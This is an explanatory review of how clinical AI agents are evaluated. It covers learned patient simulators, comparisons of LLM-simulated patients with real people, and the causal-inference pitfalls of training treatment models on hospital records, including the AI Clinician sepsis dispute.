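The model's predictions can be strange. In one published example, a 76-year-old man with sepsis had a platelet count of 151. SepsisAgent requested four-hour predictions for low, medium and very high fluids, and the model predicted platelet counts of 59, 220 and 181, respectively. No plausible effect of fluid explains that pattern. With medium fluids, the model also predicted a blood pressure of 105 over 39 with a mean of 81, although the mean for that reading should be about 61. According to the paper, the agent receives the average prediction for each variable, but these swings look more like random noise.

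The agent chose a very large amount of fluid, mainly because that option had the lowest predicted lactate. The next set of results included a liver enzyme level of −10.7, which is impossible. At hour 48, the agent was still choosing very large amounts of fluid although the man's blood pressure and lactate were normal. Many doctors would worry about fluid overload in this situation, but the simulation then classified him as well enough to leave intensive care. This is only one case, but an agent that trains on such a patient could learn that excess fluid is harmless.

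### Nine organ systems in half-hour steps

*Organ-Agents* (Chang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) divides the patient among nine LLMs, each responsible for one part of the body, such as the heart and circulation or the kidneys. Each model receives recent measurements and drug doses and predicts the next values for its own part. A component called the Correlator selects which measurements from other parts of the body to add to each model's input. *Organ-Agents* covers 125 variables, and Chang's group ran it for up to 12 hours.

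The training data came from about 15,000 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, roughly half of them with sepsis. Average squared error stayed below 0.16 for every organ system. On 22,689 patients from two hospitals in Tianjin, the error rose by 20 to 30% for the circulatory, respiratory and nervous systems, and less for the others. This is evidence that a model trained at one American hospital partly carries over to other hospitals, and EHRWorld has no comparable test. Fifteen critical care physicians each rated 30 simulated patients, giving average scores of 3.9 out of 5 for realism and 3.7 for how well the measurements fitted together.

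The low errors may owe a lot to how Chang's group prepared the data. Laboratories measure most blood values a few times a day at most, but the simulator works in half-hour steps, so the group filled the gaps by carrying the last result forward. Many of the "next" values are then copies of the previous ones. In the paper's worked example, a 53-year-old woman in a cardiac unit, the final prediction repeats the latest value exactly for five of six breathing measurements, and changes the sixth from 100 to 99.5. The paper compares several versions of the system with one another, but not with a program that repeats the last value. (Wu's group also carried laboratory results forward, in four-hour steps, so its accuracy figure raises the same question.)

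To limit the accumulation of errors, a second helper, the Compensator, adjusts predictions for which the models' own uncertainty estimates are high. In the published formulas, the Compensator learns to estimate the squared error, which is never negative, and adds that estimate to the prediction. This could raise a value that was too low, but not lower one that was too high. The paper's pseudocode subtracts the estimate instead, so it could only lower values. The actual software may avoid both problems, but the paper doesn't report how the system performs without the Compensator.

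Users can change the treatments in Organ-Agents. Chang's group tested this on patients with sepsis who had received fluids either within an hour of diagnosis or three to six hours after it. The group simulated each patient under the other timing, then matched the simulated patients with similar real patients who had been treated that way. Measurements differed modestly between the simulated and real patients, with average errors of 0.16 to 0.32, and scores for severity of illness were close.

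This goes further than the EHRWorld tests, which never depart from the recorded treatment. But the result would look much the same if the timing of fluids had no effect on the simulation, as long as the two groups of real patients had similar courses. A more informative comparison would measure how much each patient's simulated course changed with the timing, and whether real patients differed by the same amount. In another experiment, removing the drug data raised squared error from 0.150 to 0.170 for the circulation and from 0.132 to 0.155 for the immune system. Drug records therefore help prediction, but this could be because they reveal how sick a patient is. Chang's group says it plans a randomized trial in which doctors treat patients with or without the simulator's help.

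### Simulating the hospital along with the patient

The University of Tokyo model treats a patient's record as a sequence of entries (diagnoses, drug orders, laboratory tests, results, admissions and discharges) and predicts the next entry, much as an LLM predicts the next word. It also predicts how long it will be until that entry. By repeating these predictions, it generates the doctors' decisions as well as the patient's results. It might predict that the man with pneumonia will receive an antibiotic at 08:40, have a blood test the next morning and go home on Thursday.

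*High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* describes a demanding test. The researchers trained the model on records up to the end of 2022 and then simulated patients admitted in 2023. They started from noon on each day of a stay, which gave 103,579 starting points, and ran 256 simulations of up to seven days from each. The estimated probability of an event is the share of runs in which it occurs:

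$$\hat{p} = \frac{n_{\text{event}}}{256}.$$

If 26 of 256 simulated courses include a blood transfusion, the estimated probability of a transfusion is about 10%, give or take 2 percentage points from chance alone. A set of simulated courses can show how uncertain the future is, which a single one can't.

The researchers checked these probabilities for eight events, including death, discharge, transfusions and low potassium. For each event, the number of real cases was close to the number the model predicted. The simulated frequencies of common diagnoses, drugs and tests also correlated with the real ones at above 0.98. Throughout, the model beat a simple baseline that draws timelines at random from the previous year's records. On the distribution of laboratory values, for example, the typical mismatch was 0.018 for the model and 0.040 for the baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1. This baseline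 is fairly easy to beat because it ignores the individual patient, but it's more than the other three papers offer.

The Tokyo group also took more care than Mu's to keep later information out. It dated each diagnosis to when doctors made it, and removed laboratory results that had not yet come back at the starting point. The main gaps are that all the data come from one hospital and don't include vital signs. Without vital signs, the model couldn't show an agent that the man's blood pressure was falling.

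To test a clinical agent, researchers would also have to replace the simulated doctors by stopping the model from generating orders and inserting the agent's instead. The paper suggests a simpler option, editing the treatments in a patient's history and letting the simulation continue, but the experiments don't try it. It also says that using the model for simulated clinical trials may require "rigorous causal inference techniques". If a researcher deleted the antibiotics from the man's record, for example, the model would continue as if his doctors had seen no need for them.

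## Do results with simulated patients predict results with real people?

The learned models that predict lactate and blood pressure can't hold a conversation, so researchers still need an LLM or an actor to play the patient when they test how well an agent takes a history. The argument for using fixed cases assumes that agents that do well with these simulated patients will also do well with real ones. The evidence so far suggests that LLM-simulated patients make agents look better than they are. Scores from these simulations might still rank agents correctly, but nobody seems to have tested this in medicine.

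### The Oxford study

The most direct evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026), a randomized study of whether LLMs help ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

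The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, each worked through one or two scenarios as if the problem were their own. Bean et al. randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as these people on the course of action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

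Part of the loss happened because users didn't tell the models enough. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations. Bean's group read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary details. Users mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The rest of the loss came from users who saw a relevant condition and left it out of their answer. Only 34% of the models' suggestions were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions users finally listed, so users could hardly tell good suggestions from bad ones.

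The fall from 95% to 69% is the more relevant figure for clinical agents. AMIE and the agents in AgentClinic give their own diagnosis, so their scores don't depend on whether a patient picks the right suggestion from a list.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with an LLM in place of each participant. The LLM received the scenario, consulted one of the same three models and answered the same questions, ten times for each scenario and model. These 300 simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. The simulation reproduced more than half of the fall from 94.9% in naming conditions, but still overestimated people's performance on that task by at least 26 percentage points.

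An overestimate would matter less if the simulation showed which scenarios people find hard. To check this, Bean's group fitted a line for each model to predict people's accuracy on the ten scenarios from the simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated participants score 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people do too, while a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated scores don't help predict people's scores.

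| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one when talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Slope for course of action | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Slope for relevant conditions | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

For relevant conditions, the simulation did not detectably predict people's results. The slopes for course of action are also low, but they may understate how closely simulated accuracy followed people's accuracy. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the ten simulated participants were either all correct or all incorrect. If people's accuracy ranged from 20% to 60% across scenarios while simulated accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, even a perfect linear correlation would give a slope of only 0.4. The margins of error are also wide because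 there were only ten scenarios.

Exam questions were no better at predicting results with real people. The models sometimes scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%.

The participants were paid £2.25 to act as patients and did not have the symptoms they described. People with real symptoms might describe them more carefully, or might be too frightened to. The models are also old, since the data were collected from August to October 2024. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing details, but there seems to be no published replication with them, so the 34.5% figure is not an estimate for current systems.

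The study also provides little evidence about ranking agents, because it compared only three models and their users did about equally well. Command R+ was the weakest of the three at naming conditions on its own but mentioned them most often in conversation, which hints that rankings can change, although the margins of error overlap.

### Making simulated patients harder to talk to

If simulated patients are too helpful, one remedy is to make them communicate worse. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) does this with six kinds of fault. Its patients can forget when symptoms began, lack medical vocabulary, exaggerate out of anxiety, ramble, hide embarrassing facts such as heavy drinking, or insist on a diagnosis they found online. Each fault has five levels of severity, from none to extreme.

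A simulated patient that is supposed to be confused may also invent symptoms. VeriSim therefore checks each medical claim against the patient's record and a large medical vocabulary before passing it to the doctor model. "My chest feels heavy" passes if the record lists chest pain, but "I take my diabetes pill" fails if the patient doesn't have diabetes, and the simulator has to generate another response.

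Mansouri's group gave each of 300 patients two faults at intermediate levels and had seven open-weight models diagnose them. Accuracy fell by 15.3 to 24.5 percentage points, and conversations became 34% to 55% longer. The strongest model, Qwen-2.5-72B, dropped from 84.5% to 69.2%, and the weakest, Mistral-7B, from 58.0% to 33.5%. In the paper's error analysis, the most common cause was a patient who led the model off course. For example, a patient with pneumonia who keeps talking about a family trip might lead the model to look for a travel-related infection.

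The faults didn't change the ranking of the seven models, but they widened the gap between the best and the worst from 26.5 to 35.7 points. So if VeriSim's difficult patients resemble real ones, a researcher who only wanted to know which of these models was best could have used the cooperative patients.

That is a big condition, because Mansouri's group didn't test the models on real patients. The size of the fall depends on how many faults the researchers add and how severe those faults are. One fault alone caused a 9.7-point fall. Developers could probably adjust the settings until the average matched the Oxford participants' results, but the simulator might still misrepresent which cases people find hard to explain.

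A study outside medicine suggests that it is difficult to give simulators realistic faults by instructing them. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 LLM simulators played customers of an airline or a shop, with the same 165 tasks and the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers gave more information at once, were more polite and complained less when the agent made a mistake.

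Zhou's group used these findings to write a prompt that would make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person. Some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates matched those with real people less closely. The trial was small, with 50 tasks, and a better prompt might work. More capable LLMs weren't reliably better at playing customers either, so general improvements in LLMs may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues caution that clinical conversations need their own comparison with people.

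### How simulated patients' dialogue differs from people's

Two studies compare what simulated and human patients say. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 21 transcripts in which actors played patients with respiratory complaints. They gave ten LLMs the same patient details and the clinicians' original questions, then compared 1,095 pairs of answers.

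The actors' answers averaged 12.9 words. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, but Mixtral-8x7B averaged 89.7. All ten models kept closer to the clinician's question than the actors did and used fewer fillers and hesitations. The models also sounded more distressed. A classifier labeled 69.3% of the actors' answers as emotionally neutral, about 18 percentage points higher than the share for the models.

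No model was closest to the actors on every measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were closest to the actors' in meaning but were longer, while GPT-4o's matched in length but were too emotional. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari's group didn't check the measures against clinicians' judgments, and it is unclear which measures matter for testing an agent. Missing hesitations may be harmless, but a simulated patient who always answers exactly the question asked is more likely to inflate scores, because the agent never has to repeat or rephrase a question.

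The differences are larger for depression. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations of human patients with those of patients simulated by seven LLMs, each set up in two ways. The human patients averaged 18 words per message, and the simulated ones between 64 and 319, depending on the setup. The simulated patients also got better far too quickly. By about the third turn they were moving from describing their problems to reflecting on them, whereas more than 40% of the human patients were still describing problems throughout the first 16 turns. The simulated patients' mood followed much the same path each time, from negative to positive.

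Hoang's group asked 20 mental health professionals which of two simulated conversations was more like a real patient's. The majority choice matched the benchmark's ranking in about 92% of comparisons, although the test only paired simulators at least four places apart in the ranking. The benchmark's measures are therefore better supported than the respiratory study's. But both studies have a weakness in their human data. The respiratory patients were actors, and the depression conversations were acted or crowdsourced because recordings of real therapy are private. A simulator with a perfect score would resemble people playing patients, who may differ from real patients.

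### Why realistic patients can still give misleading scores

To support a simulator, developers often ask clinicians whether its patients seem realistic. In *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 2,428 cases from real visits to general practitioners and had GPT-4o-mini play the patients in a range of personas. Two senior physicians reviewed a random sample of complete conversations for factual consistency, clinical realism and fit with the assigned persona. Chen's group reports high marks on all three and strong agreement between the physicians.

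Reviewers who audit conversations can catch simulated patients who contradict their own records or talk like textbooks. Such an audit doesn't show that an agent would get the same score with real patients, because the score depends on how often patients behave in certain ways, and reviewers judge only whether each conversation is believable.

Suppose diagnosing the 58-year-old man's pneumonia depends on hearing about his fever. One agent never asks about fever but always gets the diagnosis right if he mentions it. A second agent always asks, but reasons less well and is right 70% of the time. If simulated patients volunteer the fever in 80% of conversations and real patients in only 40%, the first agent is more accurate in simulation (80% to 70%) but less accurate with real patients (40% to 70%). A physician could still find every conversation realistic, since some patients mention a fever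 and some don't.

The main finding of Chen and colleagues is that agents can be good at diagnosis and still unsafe. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy of 16 models, at 70.0%, but tried to manage 67.2% of the patients who needed a specialist instead of referring them. GPT-4o-mini simulated these patients. Real patients might mention warning signs more or less often than it does, which could change the rate of missed referrals.

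Realism ratings can favor the less accurate simulator. When Mansouri's group switched off VeriSim's fact-checking, the share of responses with invented symptoms rose from 6.7% to 24.2%, but the realism rating also rose slightly, from 4.05 to 4.18 out of 5. That increase is too small to mean much by itself, but the rating did not fall even though invented symptoms became more than three times as common.

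Evidence from other fields is somewhat more encouraging. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations in which people worked with an LLM on math tutoring or writing a document. Simulated users with detailed profiles, covering traits such as background and message style, rated the assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 (1 would mean identical order). Simulated users can therefore help predict which assistants people prefer. But preferring a tutor is quite different from giving a doctor the facts needed for a diagnosis, and the Oxford results show how badly simulation can reproduce the latter.

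### AMIE with actors and with clinic patients

AMIE is the best-studied agent across different kinds of patient. Its developers have used LLM-simulated patients to refine it, tested it with actors and, more recently, tried it in a clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients who chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment in Boston. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety reasons.

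Eight weeks later, three physicians read each patient's chart to establish the final diagnosis. Among the 98 patients who also attended their appointment, AMIE's first choice was correct in 56% of cases. The correct diagnosis was in its top three in 75% and somewhere on its list in 90%. When AMIE consulted with actors by video, its first choice was correct in 91% of cases.

The 35-point gap can't be attributed to the patients alone. The video study used a newer version of AMIE and different cases. A scripted case also has a known diagnosis that its writers expect a good doctor to reach, while some of the clinic patients needed laboratory tests or a specialist before anyone knew what was wrong. No test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 clinic patients. In those cases the chart records a clinician's judgment. The treating clinician saw AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the appointment,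 which may have influenced that judgment in AMIE's favor.

Physicians rated AMIE's conversations with real patients more highly than earlier raters had rated an older version's conversations with actors. But the patients gave lower ratings than the actors had, especially for trust. Fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest. Actors have no private information at stake, so their ratings are a poor measure of patients' trust. Distrust could also affect diagnosis if patients hold back embarrassing facts, although Brodeur's group didn't test for that.

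Real patients also did things that a case file rarely includes. Two wanted to talk about something other than the complaint on their chart. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other a mental health problem, and both had to leave the study because it excluded those concerns. Fixed cases usually start from a true statement of the main complaint, so they don't test whether an agent notices that the patient came about something else.

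The clinic sample was still easier than ordinary practice in some ways, because staff had already screened out emergencies and participants needed a computer and had to have English as their primary language. More importantly for evaluation, the study tested only AMIE. Even if one agent scores lower with real patients than with actors, that doesn't show whether another agent would have overtaken it.

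### Better conversation and changing disease

Almost all of these failures concern how patients talk, and making the disease change over time wouldn't fix them. A simulator could calculate the man's falling blood pressure perfectly and still have him recite his symptoms in order, with dates. An agent would then get too much credit for its history-taking, just as it does with a fixed case.

More realistic conversation wouldn't make a simulated patient respond to treatment either, because the facts of a fixed case don't change. A developer who wants to test both history-taking and treatment needs separate evidence for each part of the simulator, since good results for one don't make the other more credible.

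Depression is an exception, because an AI therapist looks effective when the simulated patient cheers up within a few turns whatever the therapist writes. The fast recoveries that Hoang and colleagues found are therefore errors in treatment response as well as in dialogue.

### Comparing rankings of agents

To find out whether simulated patients are good enough for choosing between agents, researchers would need to rank several agents with simulated patients and with real ones, then compare the rankings. For customer service, Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend testing agents broadly with simulators, repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

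In a clinic, researchers could randomly assign each patient to talk to one of, say, six agents before an appointment, and establish the diagnosis from the chart later, as Brodeur's group did. They could then turn each patient's record into a fixed case and test all six agents on it. The case should come from the doctor's notes and the test results, because a case based on the patient's conversation with an agent would contain only the answers to that agent's questions.

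With $n$ agents, the usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s two ranks. A high value can still hide an important error. If six agents keep the same order except that the top two swap places, $\rho$ is 0.94, but a hospital that relied on the simulation would buy the second-best agent. The study should therefore also report whether the same agent came first, and by how much.

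Such a study would need roughly 330 patients per agent to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between an agent that is right 75% of the time and one that is right 65% of the time. Six agents would need about 2,000 patients, 20 times as many as in the Boston study of AMIE. Fewer patients would be enough if the agents differed more in ability, but it would be hard to justify giving patients an agent known to be poor. Researchers might avoid this problem by having the weaker agents only take the history and hiding their diagnoses from the patient and the doctor.

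Adding actors who play the same cases would help locate the problem. If the ranking changed between LLM patients and actors, the LLM's way of talking would be the likely cause. If the ranking stayed the same with actors but changed with real patients, the cause would more likely be the scripts or role-play itself, which a better LLM wouldn't fix.

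## Can a model trained on records get the effect of a treatment right?

An agent's treatment score depends on how the simulator responds when the agent gives a drug, as well as on how well the simulated patient talks. Learned patient models predict what happens after a treatment when real doctors choose it. This can differ a lot from what would happen if the agent chose it, which is what evaluators need to know.

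Suppose a record shows that the man with pneumonia has just received a vasopressor. A well-trained model will lower his predicted chance of survival, because doctors give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low. That inference is sound when doctors choose the treatment. But if an agent orders the drug because it misread a chart, the order isn't evidence about the man's condition, and the model will still lower its prediction as if a doctor had ordered it.

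Records give $P(Y \mid A=a)$, the distribution of outcomes among patients who received treatment $a$. A treatment effect depends on $P(Y^{a})$, the distribution of outcomes if all the patients had received $a$, and confounding makes the two distributions differ.

### A treatment that saves lives but looks deadly

In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, doctors treat most of the severely ill and few of the mildly ill, and the treatment helps both groups.

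| | Patients | Treated | Deaths if treated | Deaths if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 500 | 400 (80%) | 30% | 40% |
| Mild | 500 | 100 (20%) | 5% | 10% |

The treatment lowers deaths by 7.5 percentage points. If the doctors treated nobody, 250 of the 1,000 patients would die (25%), and if they treated everybody, 175 would (17.5%). In the records, however, 120 severe and 5 mild patients die among the 500 treated (25%), while 40 severe and 40 mild patients die among the 500 untreated (16%). Comparing these two rates would wrongly suggest that treatment raises deaths by 9 points.

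If the records include severity, a model can get this right by predicting deaths within each group and then averaging over all the patients, instead of over those who happened to be treated:

$$0.5 \times 30\% + 0.5 \times 5\% = 17.5\%, \qquad 0.5 \times 40\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 25\%.$$

If the records leave out severity, the model can only learn that 25% of treated patients and 16% of untreated patients die. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal a problem, because both figures will be correct for the next thousand patients at the same hospital. More records would only make the estimates more precise. In a simulator built on this model, 16% of patients would die under an agent that never treats anyone and 25% under one that treats everyone, so the worse agent would score higher.

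Most real records fall somewhere in between, with severity measured imperfectly. Suppose the chart classifies some share of each group correctly, its mistakes are random, and the doctors act on the true severity. Adjusting for the charted severity then gives these results:

| Patients the chart classifies correctly | Estimated deaths, all treated | Estimated deaths, none treated | Apparent effect of treatment |
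|---|---|---|---|
| Severity not recorded | 25.0% | 16.0% | 9.0 points more deaths |
| 80% | 23.0% | 18.4% | 4.6 points more |
| 90% | 21.0% | 20.8% | 0.2 points more |
| 95% | 19.5% | 22.6% | 3.1 points fewer |
| 100% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 7.5 points fewer |

When the chart is right 90% of the time, a treatment that prevents three deaths in ten appears to have no effect. The errors would be smaller if doctors treated the two groups more alike, but treating sicker patients differently is much of a doctor's job. Doctors also notice signs that may never be recorded in the chart, such as mottled skin or how hard a patient is working to breathe.

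Giving a model more information about the patient doesn't always improve its estimate of a treatment's effect. The discharge diagnoses that Mu and colleagues give EHRWorld can include complications, such as septic shock, that early treatment prevents in some patients. Comparing patients with the same discharge diagnoses leaves out that benefit.

### When a blood value is both a result and a reason

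Hospital treatment is a series of decisions, and each one can change the measurements that prompt the next. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* gives the example of HIV care before 2016, when doctors started antiretroviral drugs only after a patient's count of CD4 immune cells fell below a threshold. The drugs then raised the count, which in turn influenced later treatment. Lactate has a similar role in treating the man with pneumonia. Fluid may lower it, and if it stays high, his doctors may add a vasopressor.

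Ignoring such a value gives a wrong estimate of the treatment's effect, and so does adjusting for it in the usual way. The epidemiologist James Robins introduced a solution, the g-formula, in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986). For two decisions, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^{a_0,a_1}] = \sum_{l_1} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A_0=a_0,\, L_1=l_1,\, A_1=a_1]\; P(L_1=l_1 \mid A_0=a_0).$$

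- $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the two treatments in the plan, such as fluid now and a vasopressor in four hours.
- $L_1$ is the blood value measured between the two decisions, and the sum runs over every value it can take.
- $P(L_1=l_1 \mid A_0=a_0)$ is how often each blood value occurs among patients who got the planned first treatment.
- $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A_0=a_0, L_1=l_1, A_1=a_1]$ is the average outcome among patients in the records with that first treatment, that blood value and that second treatment.
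- $\mathbb{E}[Y^{a_0,a_1}]$ is the average outcome if everyone had followed the plan.

*Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Robins and Miguel Hernán, works through an example with invented data on 32,000 people. The treatment has no effect on their final outcome, a health score where higher is better.

| First treatment | Later blood value | People | Got second treatment | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
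| No | Good | 4,000 | 40% | 84 |
| No | Bad | 12,000 | 80% | 52 |
| Yes | Good | 8,000 | 40% | 76 |
| Yes | Bad | 8,000 | 80% | 44 |

People treated both times average 54.7, and people treated neither time average 68.0, so the treatment looks harmful. Much of that gap arises because people with bad blood values were more likely to get the second treatment. Among people with the same blood value, the treated still average 8 points lower (76 against 84 for good values, and 44 against 52 for bad ones). This comparison leaves out a benefit of the first treatment, which cut the share of bad values from 75% to 50%. It also compares unlike people, since someone whose blood value is bad despite treatment is probably sicker than someone whose value is bad without it.

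The g-formula gives $84 \times 0.25 + 52 \times 0.75 = 60$ for never treating and $76 \times 0.5 + 44 \times 0.5 = 60$ for always treating. The difference is zero, which is correct.

The usual methods can also err in opposite directions. *An Introduction to G Methods* (Naimi, Cole and Kennedy, 2017) gives another invented HIV example, in which treatment raises the CD4 count by 50. The unadjusted comparison gives an increase of 60.9, adjusting for viral load gives 42.6, and the g-formula gives 50.0.

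Hernán and Robins note that the g-formula can be seen as a simulation. A program draws a blood value from those that follow the first treatment, applies the second treatment, draws an outcome, and averages over many runs. If the second treatment depends on the blood value, the program uses the agent's rule to choose it. This is essentially a rollout of a learned patient model with an agent in the doctors' place. Supporters of learned models therefore have a good theoretical argument, because generating one step at a time from the full history is the right kind of calculation.

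The result is a treatment effect only if three conditions hold:

- There are no unmeasured common causes. Everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome must be in the history. If the blood value were missing from the textbook's data, the formula would give 54.7 and 68.0 again.
- Doctors have actually tried every relevant treatment. For each history the plan can lead to, some patients in the records must have received the treatment that the plan calls for next.
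- The treatments are well defined. "One liter of fluid" can mean 15 minutes or four hours, and, as Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out, a record may show that a doctor ordered a drug but not that the patient got it.

Researchers can check from the data whether doctors tried a treatment, but they have to argue from knowledge of the disease and of how doctors decide that there are no unmeasured common causes. Real histories are also too varied for simple averages like those in the table. Programs such as *gfoRmula*, a package for the R language, instead fit a statistical model to each part of the formula, and a model that fits badly can bias the answer even when all three conditions hold.

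### Agents that depart from usual care

The more an agent's treatment differs from the doctors', the fewer records there are of patients treated its way. Suppose it agrees with them 70% of the time, and an average stay involves 13 decisions. The share of patients whose real treatment matched the agent's plan throughout would be about

$$0.7^{13} \approx 1\%.$$

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues found even less overlap in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They applied reinforcement learning, which searches for the policy with the best expected outcome, to the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly what the new policy recommended. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most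 common choice matched only 167 patients.

Researchers who reweight real patients can see this shortage by counting how many patients are left, but a learned patient model produces a prediction for any treatment, however rare. When Gottesman's group used a model built from the records to estimate the new policy's value, the estimate was as high as if no patients had died and stays had been less than half as long, although 21% of the patients actually died.

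The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had been treated aggressively, and many had died anyway. The algorithm had almost no data on what happens to them without treatment, so it estimated that withholding treatment might be better.

Zhao suggests treating a policy's distance from past practice as a sign of how much of it remains untested. This makes evaluation difficult because the agents a hospital would most want to simulate are those that depart from what doctors already do, and records are least informative about them.

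### The AI Clinician dispute

Researchers argued over most of these problems in 2018 and 2019, after *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues) presented a system that recommended doses of fluid and vasopressor. The AI Clinician sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and learned from 13,666 intensive-care admissions how often each of 25 dose combinations led from one state to another. It then found the dosing policy with the highest expected survival.

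Komorowski's group tested the AI Clinician on the records of 79,073 admissions to other hospitals. On a scale where survival counts as 100 and death as −100, the estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. Roughly converted, that would mean cutting deaths from about 22% to about 8%. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations had the lowest death rate.

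In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that in the results Komorowski's group had published, a policy of giving neither drug to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. They blamed the evaluation method, which gives weight only to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. Some very sick patients die despite good care. These deaths lower the doctors' score, but an AI policy can keep them out of its own score by recommending a different treatment.

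Jeter's group also rebuilt the system with 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. The rebuilt version recommended no treatment for one of them during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski's group replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) with what seems a fair objection: this was a different model, trained on different patients, and one patient proves little.

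A stronger criticism concerned the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The summary of that step may show a normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, so a model could learn that patients with normal blood pressure benefit from the drug. The reply conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available data.

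Komorowski's group agreed that the method had kept only the healthiest patients when scoring the no-drug policy. They argued that the same bias couldn't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician prescribed more vasopressor than the doctors did. This rules out the simplest version of the criticism, but a policy can prescribe a lot of vasopressor overall and still match the doctors' decisions mainly for patients who were likely to survive.

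According to the reply, the AI Clinician could choose only treatments that doctors gave fairly often, and in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended one. This restriction is a sensible safeguard for a single decision, but a series of individually common choices can still be rare as a whole.

When Komorowski's group simulated patients under the doctors' own policy, 22.47% died, against 22.5% in reality. This is good evidence that the model reproduces usual care, but little evidence about its accuracy under other policies. In the invented hospital, a model that leaves out severity would pass the same test perfectly and still be wrong about whether the treatment helps. The doctors there treat half the patients, so the model predicts $0.5 \times 25\% + 0.5 \times 16\% = 20.5\%$ deaths, which is exactly how many occur.

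The two sides agreed more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Komorowski's group stressed that the AI Clinician was far from ready to direct patients' treatment and needed testing in real time. Komorowski, Celi and their colleague Aldo Faisal had also coauthored the 2018 paper by Gottesman's group, which had already undercut one of the AI Clinician's main results. It showed that deaths can be lowest among patients whose actual doses match a policy's recommendations, even if the policy is random or never treats anyone. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so patients whose doses were close to a low recommendation tend to do well.

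All three also helped write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), which tells readers of such studies to ask whether the AI had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients really contributed to the estimate, and whether the policy will behave as intended in practice. It concludes that records are more reliable for refining existing care than for discovering new treatments.

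Jeter's group was right that the evidence didn't show the AI Clinician would save lives, but they didn't show that it would increase deaths, and the records weren't enough to determine either. Two large randomized trials, CLASSIC (2022) and CLOVERS (2023), have since tested the general direction of its advice by comparing less fluid with more in patients with sepsis. In CLOVERS, the patients who got less fluid also started vasopressors earlier. Death rates were almost the same in both groups of each trial. Neither trial tailored doses to each patient as the AI Clinician does, so the results don't refute it, but they show no sign of a benefit as large as its score implied.

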